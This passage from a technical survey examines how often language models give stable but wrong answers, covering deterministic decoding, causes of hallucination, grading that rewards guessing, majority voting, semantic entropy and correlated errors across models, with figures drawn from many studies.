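Real models show the same trade-off, though usually in a milder form. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average on MMLU, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points more likely to get all five wordings of a question right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right. In about half of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, one model did better on the first measure and the other did better on the second, but both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs.

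A model wrote the new wordings, so they may not match how real users phrase things. In the few cases where a new wording changed the meaning, a correct answer could count as an error. But testing more wordings can only increase the share of questions with mixed results. Most of the models tested were small or old by late 2026, and the rates may differ for the strongest models.

### Does deterministic generation hide abilities and failures?

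*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) raises a more radical objection, that repeatable output is the wrong goal. It argues that a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and that reducing this to one reply per prompt hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. The paper accepts exact repeatability for debugging, software tests and some kinds of training, but opposes making it the default. It favours stable frequencies of different replies, and a stable meaning, even if individual replies vary.

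Their formal argument applies to the example with answers A and B. The chance of success under sampling is the total probability of all acceptable replies. If B is correct, this total is 54%, but a test with greedy decoding produces only A and scores the model at zero. The paper describes greedy decoding as choosing the most probable complete reply. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee this, but the argument doesn't depend on that assumption.

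The first experiment tested 17 models on four language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Joshi and colleagues altered the questions in ways that should not change the answers, then divided accuracy on the altered questions by accuracy on the originals. They calculated this ratio for one greedy answer and for the most common answer among ten samples. For GPT-4o, it was between 0.75 and 0.84 with greedy decoding and between 0.87 and 0.93 with ten samples. Most other models showed a similar gap, but Vicuna-7B did slightly better with greedy decoding on the review task. The ratio also rises when a model does worse on the original questions, so it alone doesn't show which method gives more correct answers.

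In the second experiment, models had to detect sentiment and sarcasm in online reviews and comments after seeing four or eight worked examples. For most models, the most common answer among 16 samples was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the greedy answer. The gains were smaller for Llama-3 70B, a strong model, peaking at about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. The researchers often found that the greedy answer was wrong while most of the samples were right. The paper's chart of accuracy against the number of samples is still labeled "Placeholder", so its curves deserve little weight.

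If the answer is a single token at the start of the reply, greedy decoding already picks the most probable answer, and a vote over enough samples would pick the same one. Large gains from voting are plausible only when several different texts lead to the same answer, as they do for B in the table of first tokens.

In the third experiment, models wrote news summaries that had to meet requirements on content, length and style. With greedy decoding, Llama-3 met all the requirements 48% of the time. When a program picked the best of eight samples, the rate rose to 64%. For Mixtral-8×22B it rose from 49% to 68%, and for the small model Phi-2 from 30% to 35%. But the program picked samples using the same scores that later determined success, and one of these compared the summary with a reference written by a person, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. The results table has no figures for a single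 random sample, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from randomness and how much from eight attempts and a good selector.

All three experiments compare one greedy answer with a method that uses many samples. They give some evidence that one greedy answer understates what a model can do with more attempts, but they don't show that exact repeatability causes the difference.

Joshi and colleagues report that tests with greedy decoding miss rare but dangerous replies. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply to a prompt when sampled, but its greedy reply is harmless. Greedy tests of that prompt will never find the harmful reply, while 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of including it, and 300 have a 95% chance. This matters most if the public service uses sampling, because its users will get replies that the test could not produce. If the service also uses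 greedy decoding, this prompt won't produce the harmful reply, but a reworded version might.

*Stochastic CHAOS* lists the absence of sampling as a requirement for exact repeatability. The best reply is that sampling with a fixed seed is also repeatable on a server that always computes the same probabilities, such as one that runs Vosti.

A tester could therefore run a prompt with the seeds 1 to 100 on a deterministic server and record the seeds, the settings and the software version. Anyone with the same setup could reproduce all 100 replies exactly, and the frequency of each answer would estimate its probability under the model. In the example with answers A and B, about 54 of the replies would give B. Generating 100 replies takes about 100 times as much computation as generating one.

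Recording the seeds does not remove chance from the estimate. The count of B would typically be off by about five, so one set of 100 seeds might give 49 and another 59. The tester can see this variation only by running new seeds, and should choose them in advance so that nobody can pick a favourable set.

Testers also learn little about other wordings by sampling one prompt repeatedly. In the experiment at temperature 0.7, Faghih and colleagues compared five samples of one wording with one sample of each of five wordings. Using different wordings raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A tester who wants to know how a model handles a question, rather than one prompt, therefore needs recorded seeds for several wordings.

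## How often are repeatable answers wrong, and why?

The share of stable answers that are wrong varies widely. It was about 6% for two large models in the study of financial questions described earlier, and 61% for a small model on medical exam questions. An average of such figures would mean little because studies differ in their models, questions, and whether they rerun a prompt or reword it. Errors repeat because training text contains falsehoods, some facts are too rare to learn, and a faulty procedure fails the same way each time. Common grading methods also reward a model for guessing instead of saying "I don't know".

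### Stable errors across rewordings

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five models that can run on an ordinary computer. At temperature zero, each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical collections: MedQA (US licensing exams), MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts). Every question came in five styles: the original wording, a formal version, a simple version, a bare version and one that told the model to act as a physician. The consistency score is the share of the five answers that match the most common one, so the answers A, B, B, B, A score 0.6.

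Gemma 2, the smallest model, had the highest average consistency on all three collections, from 0.845 to 0.888. It was also the least accurate of the four instruction-tuned models, at 33.0% to 43.5%. Meditron, a medical model without instruction tuning, did worse. On MedQA, Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 of the 200 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. For example, on a question about a woman whose chest pain woke her at night, it chose propranolol every time, but the correct answer was isosorbide dinitrate.

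In this case, agreement did not indicate correctness. Gemma 2 was right on 39% of the questions where all five styles gave the same answer, and its most common answer was right on 41% of the other 73 questions.

The models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The answer options also stayed in the same order across styles, so a tendency to pick a particular letter would look like consistent medical judgment. Some comparisons between models are also uncertain. Llama 3.2 scored 49% on MedQA and Gemma 2 scored 40%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Llama 3.2's lead on PubMedQA, 65% to 33%, was clear.

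### Stable errors across reruns

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) sent identical prompts ten times each to much larger models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models had to select genes from a table of statistics comparing gene activity under two conditions. DESeq2, a standard statistical program, provided the reference selection. Riasat measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Two lists of 20 genes with five in common score 5/35, or 0.14.

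| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select genes that pass the usual significance threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Select genes that pass only a looser threshold | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Pick the top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the borderline genes, each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's mostly differed from it, and Claude's had no gene in common with it. In a separate ranking task, Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

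The study used only one dataset, and its fixed standard, DESeq2's output, may not be biologically correct. A score of zero can also mean the model returned an empty list. Since the threshold tasks require reading only one column of the table, Claude's zeros might reflect a problem with how it processed the table.

Models also gave fairly stable answers when rerun at temperature zero on a graduate economics exam. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. The models answered every version of every problem in each of five waves. Of 45,402 graded responses, 52.5% were correct. The consistency score starts at 1 and drops by 0.2 each time the answer changes between waves. It averaged about 0.87, which corresponds to roughly 0.65 changes out of a possible four.

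In 20.4% of 2,157 pairings of a model with a problem, the model failed all ten attempts at the ordinary versions. The wrong answers may have differed, so 20.4% is an upper limit on how often a model gave the same wrong answer all ten times.

Other versions contained a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. Adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points but barely changed average consistency. Consistency fell by 0.015 for the 17 models that reason by default and rose by about 0.017 for the five with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that models without a reasoning mode repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models vary their answers. This is plausible, but the differences are small, and Akimitsu inferred it from separate changes in accuracy and consistency without counting repeated wrong answers. The study also accessed the models through a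 service that forwards requests to various providers, so the servers may have caused some of the changes in the answers.

Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, studied reruns that involved chance. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. The study ran four small models 20 times on each of 400 questions about science, general knowledge, mathematics and logic. In 84% of the 1,600 model-question pairs, all 20 runs gave the same answer.

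The paper reports 78 "stable-wrong" cases, of which 98.7% were unanimous. But it counts a case only if the answer also settled early within each run, so the total leaves out many other unanimous errors. The 78 cases made up 13.4% of those in which the most common answer was wrong, which implies about 582 such cases. Since only 256 of the 1,600 cases were not unanimous, at least about 326 of the wrong answers must have been unanimous, or roughly a quarter of all unanimous answers.

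Agreement between runs was still a useful sign of correctness for these models. When the share of runs that gave the most common answer rose by ten percentage points, the odds that this answer was right rose by a factor of 1.39, which would raise a 50% chance to 58%.

### Why the same error comes back

When 20 sampled runs all return the same wrong answer, the model usually assigns that answer nearly all the probability. An answer with a probability of 90% will appear in all 20 runs only 12% of the time, while one with a probability of 99% will do so 82% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the model can repeat a wrong answer every time even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

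*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains where such errors come from and defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model produces. The simplest cause is false text in the training data. Suppose 70 of 100 passages on a topic repeat a myth and 30 correct it. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the myth a probability of 70%, and greedy decoding may return it every time. Later training can remove some such errors, including common misconceptions.

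Rare facts cause errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Their mathematical argument compares producing a valid answer with judging whether an answer is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge, by accepting a statement when the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. Now test this judge on a mixture, half valid statements from the training distribution and half errors drawn at random. If the judge often fails, the model must also produce errors:

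error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is small. δ compares the probability that the model and the training distribution give to the statements the judge accepts. Ordinary training on text tends to make δ small. Nobody can work out a birthday that isn't in the training text, so both the judge and the model fail on such facts.

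The paper uses a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, based on how many appear there exactly once. If many facts appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. In a simplified setting, a model's error rate after initial training on text is at least roughly the share of facts that appear once. For birthdays, if that share is 20%, with 100 million training examples and δ equal to zero, the full formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. Capitals of countries appear many times, so the formula gives no such minimum for them.

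Errors about rare facts may vary from run to run. A model that has not learned a person's birthday may spread its probability over many dates, so that sampling gives a different date each time, as happened with Kalai's birthday. Greedy decoding would give the same wrong date every time, removing the variation that could have alerted a user to the error.

A model with a faulty procedure can keep making the same kind of error however much text it was trained on. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, but the correct answer is one. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered correctly by spelling the word out and checking each letter.

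Trigram models, an older kind of language model, are a more extreme example because they predict each word from only the two words before it. Suppose a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Its input is "out of" in both cases, so it assigns the same probabilities to the next word. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences, and more training text would not help.

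Models can also learn errors from other models. Gemma 2 learned partly by imitating a larger model, and Hariprasad suggests that it copied that model's mistakes along with its confidence, but the study did not test this explanation.

### How grading rewards guessing

These causes explain why a model lacks the right answer, but it could still reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that standard grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, which is a reply that declines to answer. If a guess is right with probability p, its expected score is

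p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining always scores 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. For example, a model that guesses at random on 365 unknown birthdays scores one point on average.

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a factual error. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they can unintentionally select for guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the effect carries over into training when developers also use a benchmark to reward a model in reinforcement learning.

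*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse the accuracy ranking.

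More generally, if a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score of answering is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets L to t/(1 − t). The table shows this score at three levels of confidence, and abstaining scores 0 in every row.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
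|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure of its answer should give it when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and abstain when the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2 instead of 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues propose that graders state the penalty in the prompt, and that they do this in the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialized tests of hallucination. When the penalty is hidden, the scoring rule determines whether a cautious or a bold model wins. Stating the penalty lets the same model adapt to either rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, applies a penalty of 4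 without telling the systems, because it measures how the products behave as sold. That penalty makes answering worthwhile at 80% confidence.

### Tests of the proposal

In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether new scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing errors. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point per error, the method raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The pattern was the same for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method also improved scores when the prompt stated the penalty.

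When told the scoring rule, these four models generally abstained more as the required confidence rose. But without the added method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models did not follow the rule closely, because they responded to an explicit option to abstain rather than to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the abstention rate, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

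The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. When Moon also showed them a proposed answer and stated the probability that it was correct, their choices to give it or abstain still barely followed the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Training one model on examples with different thresholds did not make it follow new thresholds consistently.

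A program outside the model can enforce the threshold instead, by estimating the probability that each answer is right and withholding answers that fall below the threshold. A stricter threshold then never lets more answers through, but the method still depends on good estimates. In Moon's tests at the 75% threshold, a program adjusted on one set of questions did worse on another set than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain".

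### Objections

The scoring argument shows what grading rewards, but it does not measure how many errors grading causes. The experiment with the four large models compared ways of using already trained models and did not train any under the new scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that grading makes hallucination worse, but argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some errors anyway.

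OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, responds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it uses only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses the theory of computation to show that, for some families of problems, no program can give the right answer in every case, so a system that never errs may have to leave many of them unanswered. These positions are compatible, since a system can avoid errors by answering fewer questions.

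Tests also differ from ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely say how confident an answer must be when they ask a question. Grading every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "probably 1912", and it counts harmless and dangerous errors equally.

Penalties for wrong answers do little to prevent high-confidence errors. If a model assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer, its expected score is still 0.90 with a penalty of 9, so it should still answer. Better scoring can discourage guesses about rare facts, where a model's probability is often spread across many answers. It does much less when a widespread myth or a faulty procedure makes the model assign nearly all its probability to the same wrong answer on every run.

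## When is agreement evidence of truth?

Agreement between answers is evidence that they are right only if right answers agree more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When asked each question several more times, it gives the same answer every time for 720 of the 800 questions it got right and 60 of the 200 it got wrong. Of the 780 answers it repeats every time, 720 are right, or 92%, compared with 80% of all answers. If the model repeated wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, the figure would stay at 80%.

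Exact reruns of a deterministic model always agree, so a thousand matching answers are no better evidence than one. Methods that rely on agreement therefore need some source of variation, such as random sampling, reworded questions or a second model.

### Majority voting

The best-known method, self-consistency, samples several worked solutions to a question and returns the most common final answer. The idea is that correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports higher accuracy in arithmetic and commonsense reasoning, with most of the gain coming from the first five or ten samples. In one test on GSM8K, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

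Whether voting helps on a particular question depends on which answer the model favours. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each run is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over five runs is right if at least three of them are:

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five runs are right. If p is 0.6, they add up to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. If p is 0.4, the total is 0.317.

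| Number of runs | Vote is right if p = 0.6 | Vote is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question five times independently, with a 60% chance of being right each time, five matching answers are right 88% of the time. If the chance is 40%, they are right only 12% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, unanimous answers are right half the time, the same as single answers, and the user can't tell the two kinds apart by counting votes.

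With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each gets 10%, and the right answer wins if there are enough samples. If one wrong answer gets 40%, that answer wins. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. The claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy always rises with more samples is therefore too strong.

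Bay and Yearick also analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% with about 64 answers, after which it levelled off, although at least one of the 256 answers was right for 88% of the problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in more than half of the cases where voting succeeded, the correct answer won because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

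Voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the largest gains on single questions were bigger than the largest losses.

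This problem also affects reasoning models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8B model on MATH-500, this probability rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, which left fewer problems where matching errors could affect the vote. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting still achieved about the same share of the possible improvement.

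### Agreement in meaning

Voting is easy when answers are numbers or letters, but two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort sampled answers into groups before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. Another language model or a specialized program judges this. For the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group. The semantic entropy is

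SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, p(c) is its probability, and the sum runs over all groups. The probability comes from the model's token probabilities or, in a simpler version, from the share of samples in the group.

In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answered "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is incorrect. If eight of ten samples gave the first answer and two gave the second, the semantic entropy would be 0.50, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. A high value is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

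Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. But the method can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes just as 1998, the program treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

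Farquhar and colleagues' method targets answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well detectors catch self-consistent errors, which they define as wrong greedy answers that have the same meaning as all 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. For four models and two sets of factual questions, they built one test in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors and another in which none were. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.36 to 0.54 on the first test and 0.82 to 0.92 on the second. The low AUROC on the first follows almost directly from the definition, because the entropy is zero when all the samples have the same meaning, and no right answer can score lower.

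Other detectors, including ones that don't compare samples, also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the score of a small classifier trained to spot errors from the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

### Consistency and accuracy on financial questions

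The financial study by Zhang and colleagues shows how these limits affect a whole set of answers from stronger models. They drew 200 questions from each of four datasets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, the Chartered Market Technician exam, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports. For each question and each kind of alteration, one model wrote three new versions and another checked them. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the original and the three new versions. An observation is one question paired with one kind of alteration, and it counts as consistent if the answers score at least 0.8 on an agreement scale from 0 to 1.

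| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Consistent answers were wrong about one-sixth as often as inconsistent ones. They still contained 60% of all the errors (1,213 of 2,014) because there were almost nine times as many of them.

In the same counts, 93% of the right observations and 60% of the wrong ones were consistent. Disagreement is more informative than agreement here. Knowing that an answer is consistent raises the chance that it is right only from 91.3% to 94.2%, while knowing that it is inconsistent lowers the chance to 66.3%. A user who discarded every inconsistent answer would cut the error rate by a third, but would also lose 1,577 right answers while removing 801 wrong ones.

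Zhang and colleagues found that 77.7% of the consistent errors repeated the same wrong answer on every version. They also found that the share of observations that were consistent but wrong fell only from 7.2% at a threshold of 0.5 to 5.05% at a threshold of 1. They conclude that these errors are not borderline cases. The threshold test supports this less than it seems to, because four multiple-choice answers can produce only a few scores. The score is 1 if all four match and 0.59 if three match, so any threshold between 0.6 and 1 selects the same cases.

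Consistent answers accounted for 48% of the errors on the easier CFA level but 83% on FinQA. All the questions were about finance. The 23,170 observations reuse the same 800 questions, so they provide much less independent evidence than 23,170 different questions would.

### Agreement between models

A second model can expose an error that the first one always repeats, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. In the financial study, both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 observations they had in common. The researchers calculated that independent failures would produce 44.92 shared errors, so the actual number was 3.54 times as high. However, their baseline seems to cover errors of any kind, not just consistent ones. The two models shared 282 errors of any kind, which would make the ratio about 6.3.

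Some questions are hard for every model, which could explain part of this excess without any shared misconception. A hard question can also count several times, once for each kind of alteration, so the 159 cases may come from far fewer questions.

Agreement between two models is more revealing when measured only on questions that both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different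 designs.

Random choice sets a low baseline for how often two models pick the same wrong option, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15. The baseline predicted about five. Results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Opus 4.7, the wrong options matched on 6 of 12 questions, which could more easily be chance.

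Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Tan and colleagues' questions had free-text answers, which allow many different mistakes, and the second model had to repeat the error in every sample for it to count. They used this difference between models to improve error detection. A second model read the first model's answer, and they trained a classifier on the second model's internal activations. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Training the classifier requires answers already marked right or wrong.

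Correlated errors also reduce the value of a large panel. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n models, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The correlation is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models with a correlation of about 0.39, which makes the nine worth about two independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth fewer than three.

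A panel can also do worse than its best member, because a simple vote counts weak models as much as strong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%. If three models answer two-option questions and fail independently, with one right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, their majority vote is right 79% of the time. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines letting a second model overrule the first model's majority answer. This can improve a weaker model's results, but the tests did not establish an advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

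### Consistency in agents and medical models

Repeated runs of an agent can agree in their actions as well as their answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Each agent could search for documents, read them and submit an answer, and it tried every question ten times at temperature 0.7. When an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it followed four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

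Difficulty explains much of this gap, because agents behave more consistently on easy questions and get more of them right. On the 36 hardest questions, three of the four models did worse when they were consistent. The scoring partly caused this reversal. For example, it marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". A more forgiving score removed the reversal, but only about 30% of the consistent failures on hard questions were mismatches of this kind, and the other 70% were real errors.

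Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Mehta attributes this to systematic errors, which arise when an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong path. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 points, to 87% or 88%, for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point.

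In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied whether a model agrees with its own earlier work. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. It is consistent if it chooses "none of the above". They compared ten models' consistency on medical concepts with how often the models repeated errors that physicians had confirmed.

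The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on medical exam questions. If there were no true link, a result this strong would occur about 4% of the time. But within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

The comparison is observational and covers only ten models, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would look consistent on many of the tests and miss its own errors. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from consistency. The link also weakened substantially when they removed one test, which checks whether a model endorses its own answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete.

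### When to rely on agreement

Agreement is useful evidence when a model's wrong answers vary. Random sampling reveals only some kinds of variation, so it helps to change irrelevant features of the question too. When Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%. The sample is small, but the fall suggests some of the model's agreement came from a preference for certain letters. Shuffling would not expose a misconception about the subject.

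Agreement between runs or models is stronger evidence of truth when their errors are independent. Separate random draws from one model are not enough, because they all come from the same probabilities, which can favour a wrong answer. Using models from different companies helps somewhat, but Kim and colleagues' results show that it doesn't make the errors independent.

Nobody can tell from unlabelled answers how well these conditions hold. Ding analysed 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. Agreement correlated with correctness in all 12 comparisons, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On GPQA, when at least 80% of a model's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 28% of the time for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning.

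A user therefore needs a sample of questions from the same domain with known answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking such a sample before relying on a consistency filter. Suppose the user checks 200 randomly chosen answers on which the runs agreed and finds 12 errors. The estimated error rate among such answers is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. If that is too high for the intended use, collecting more votes from the same model won't solve the problem, because most of the remaining errors may be ones it repeats. The estimate applies only to that model and that kind of question, so the user needs a new sample if either changes.

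## What does a formal proof establish about an answer?

A formal proof establishes that a precise statement follows from stated axioms, definitions and premises. It doesn't establish that the premises are true or that the statement matches the original question.

### From a sentence to a checked proof

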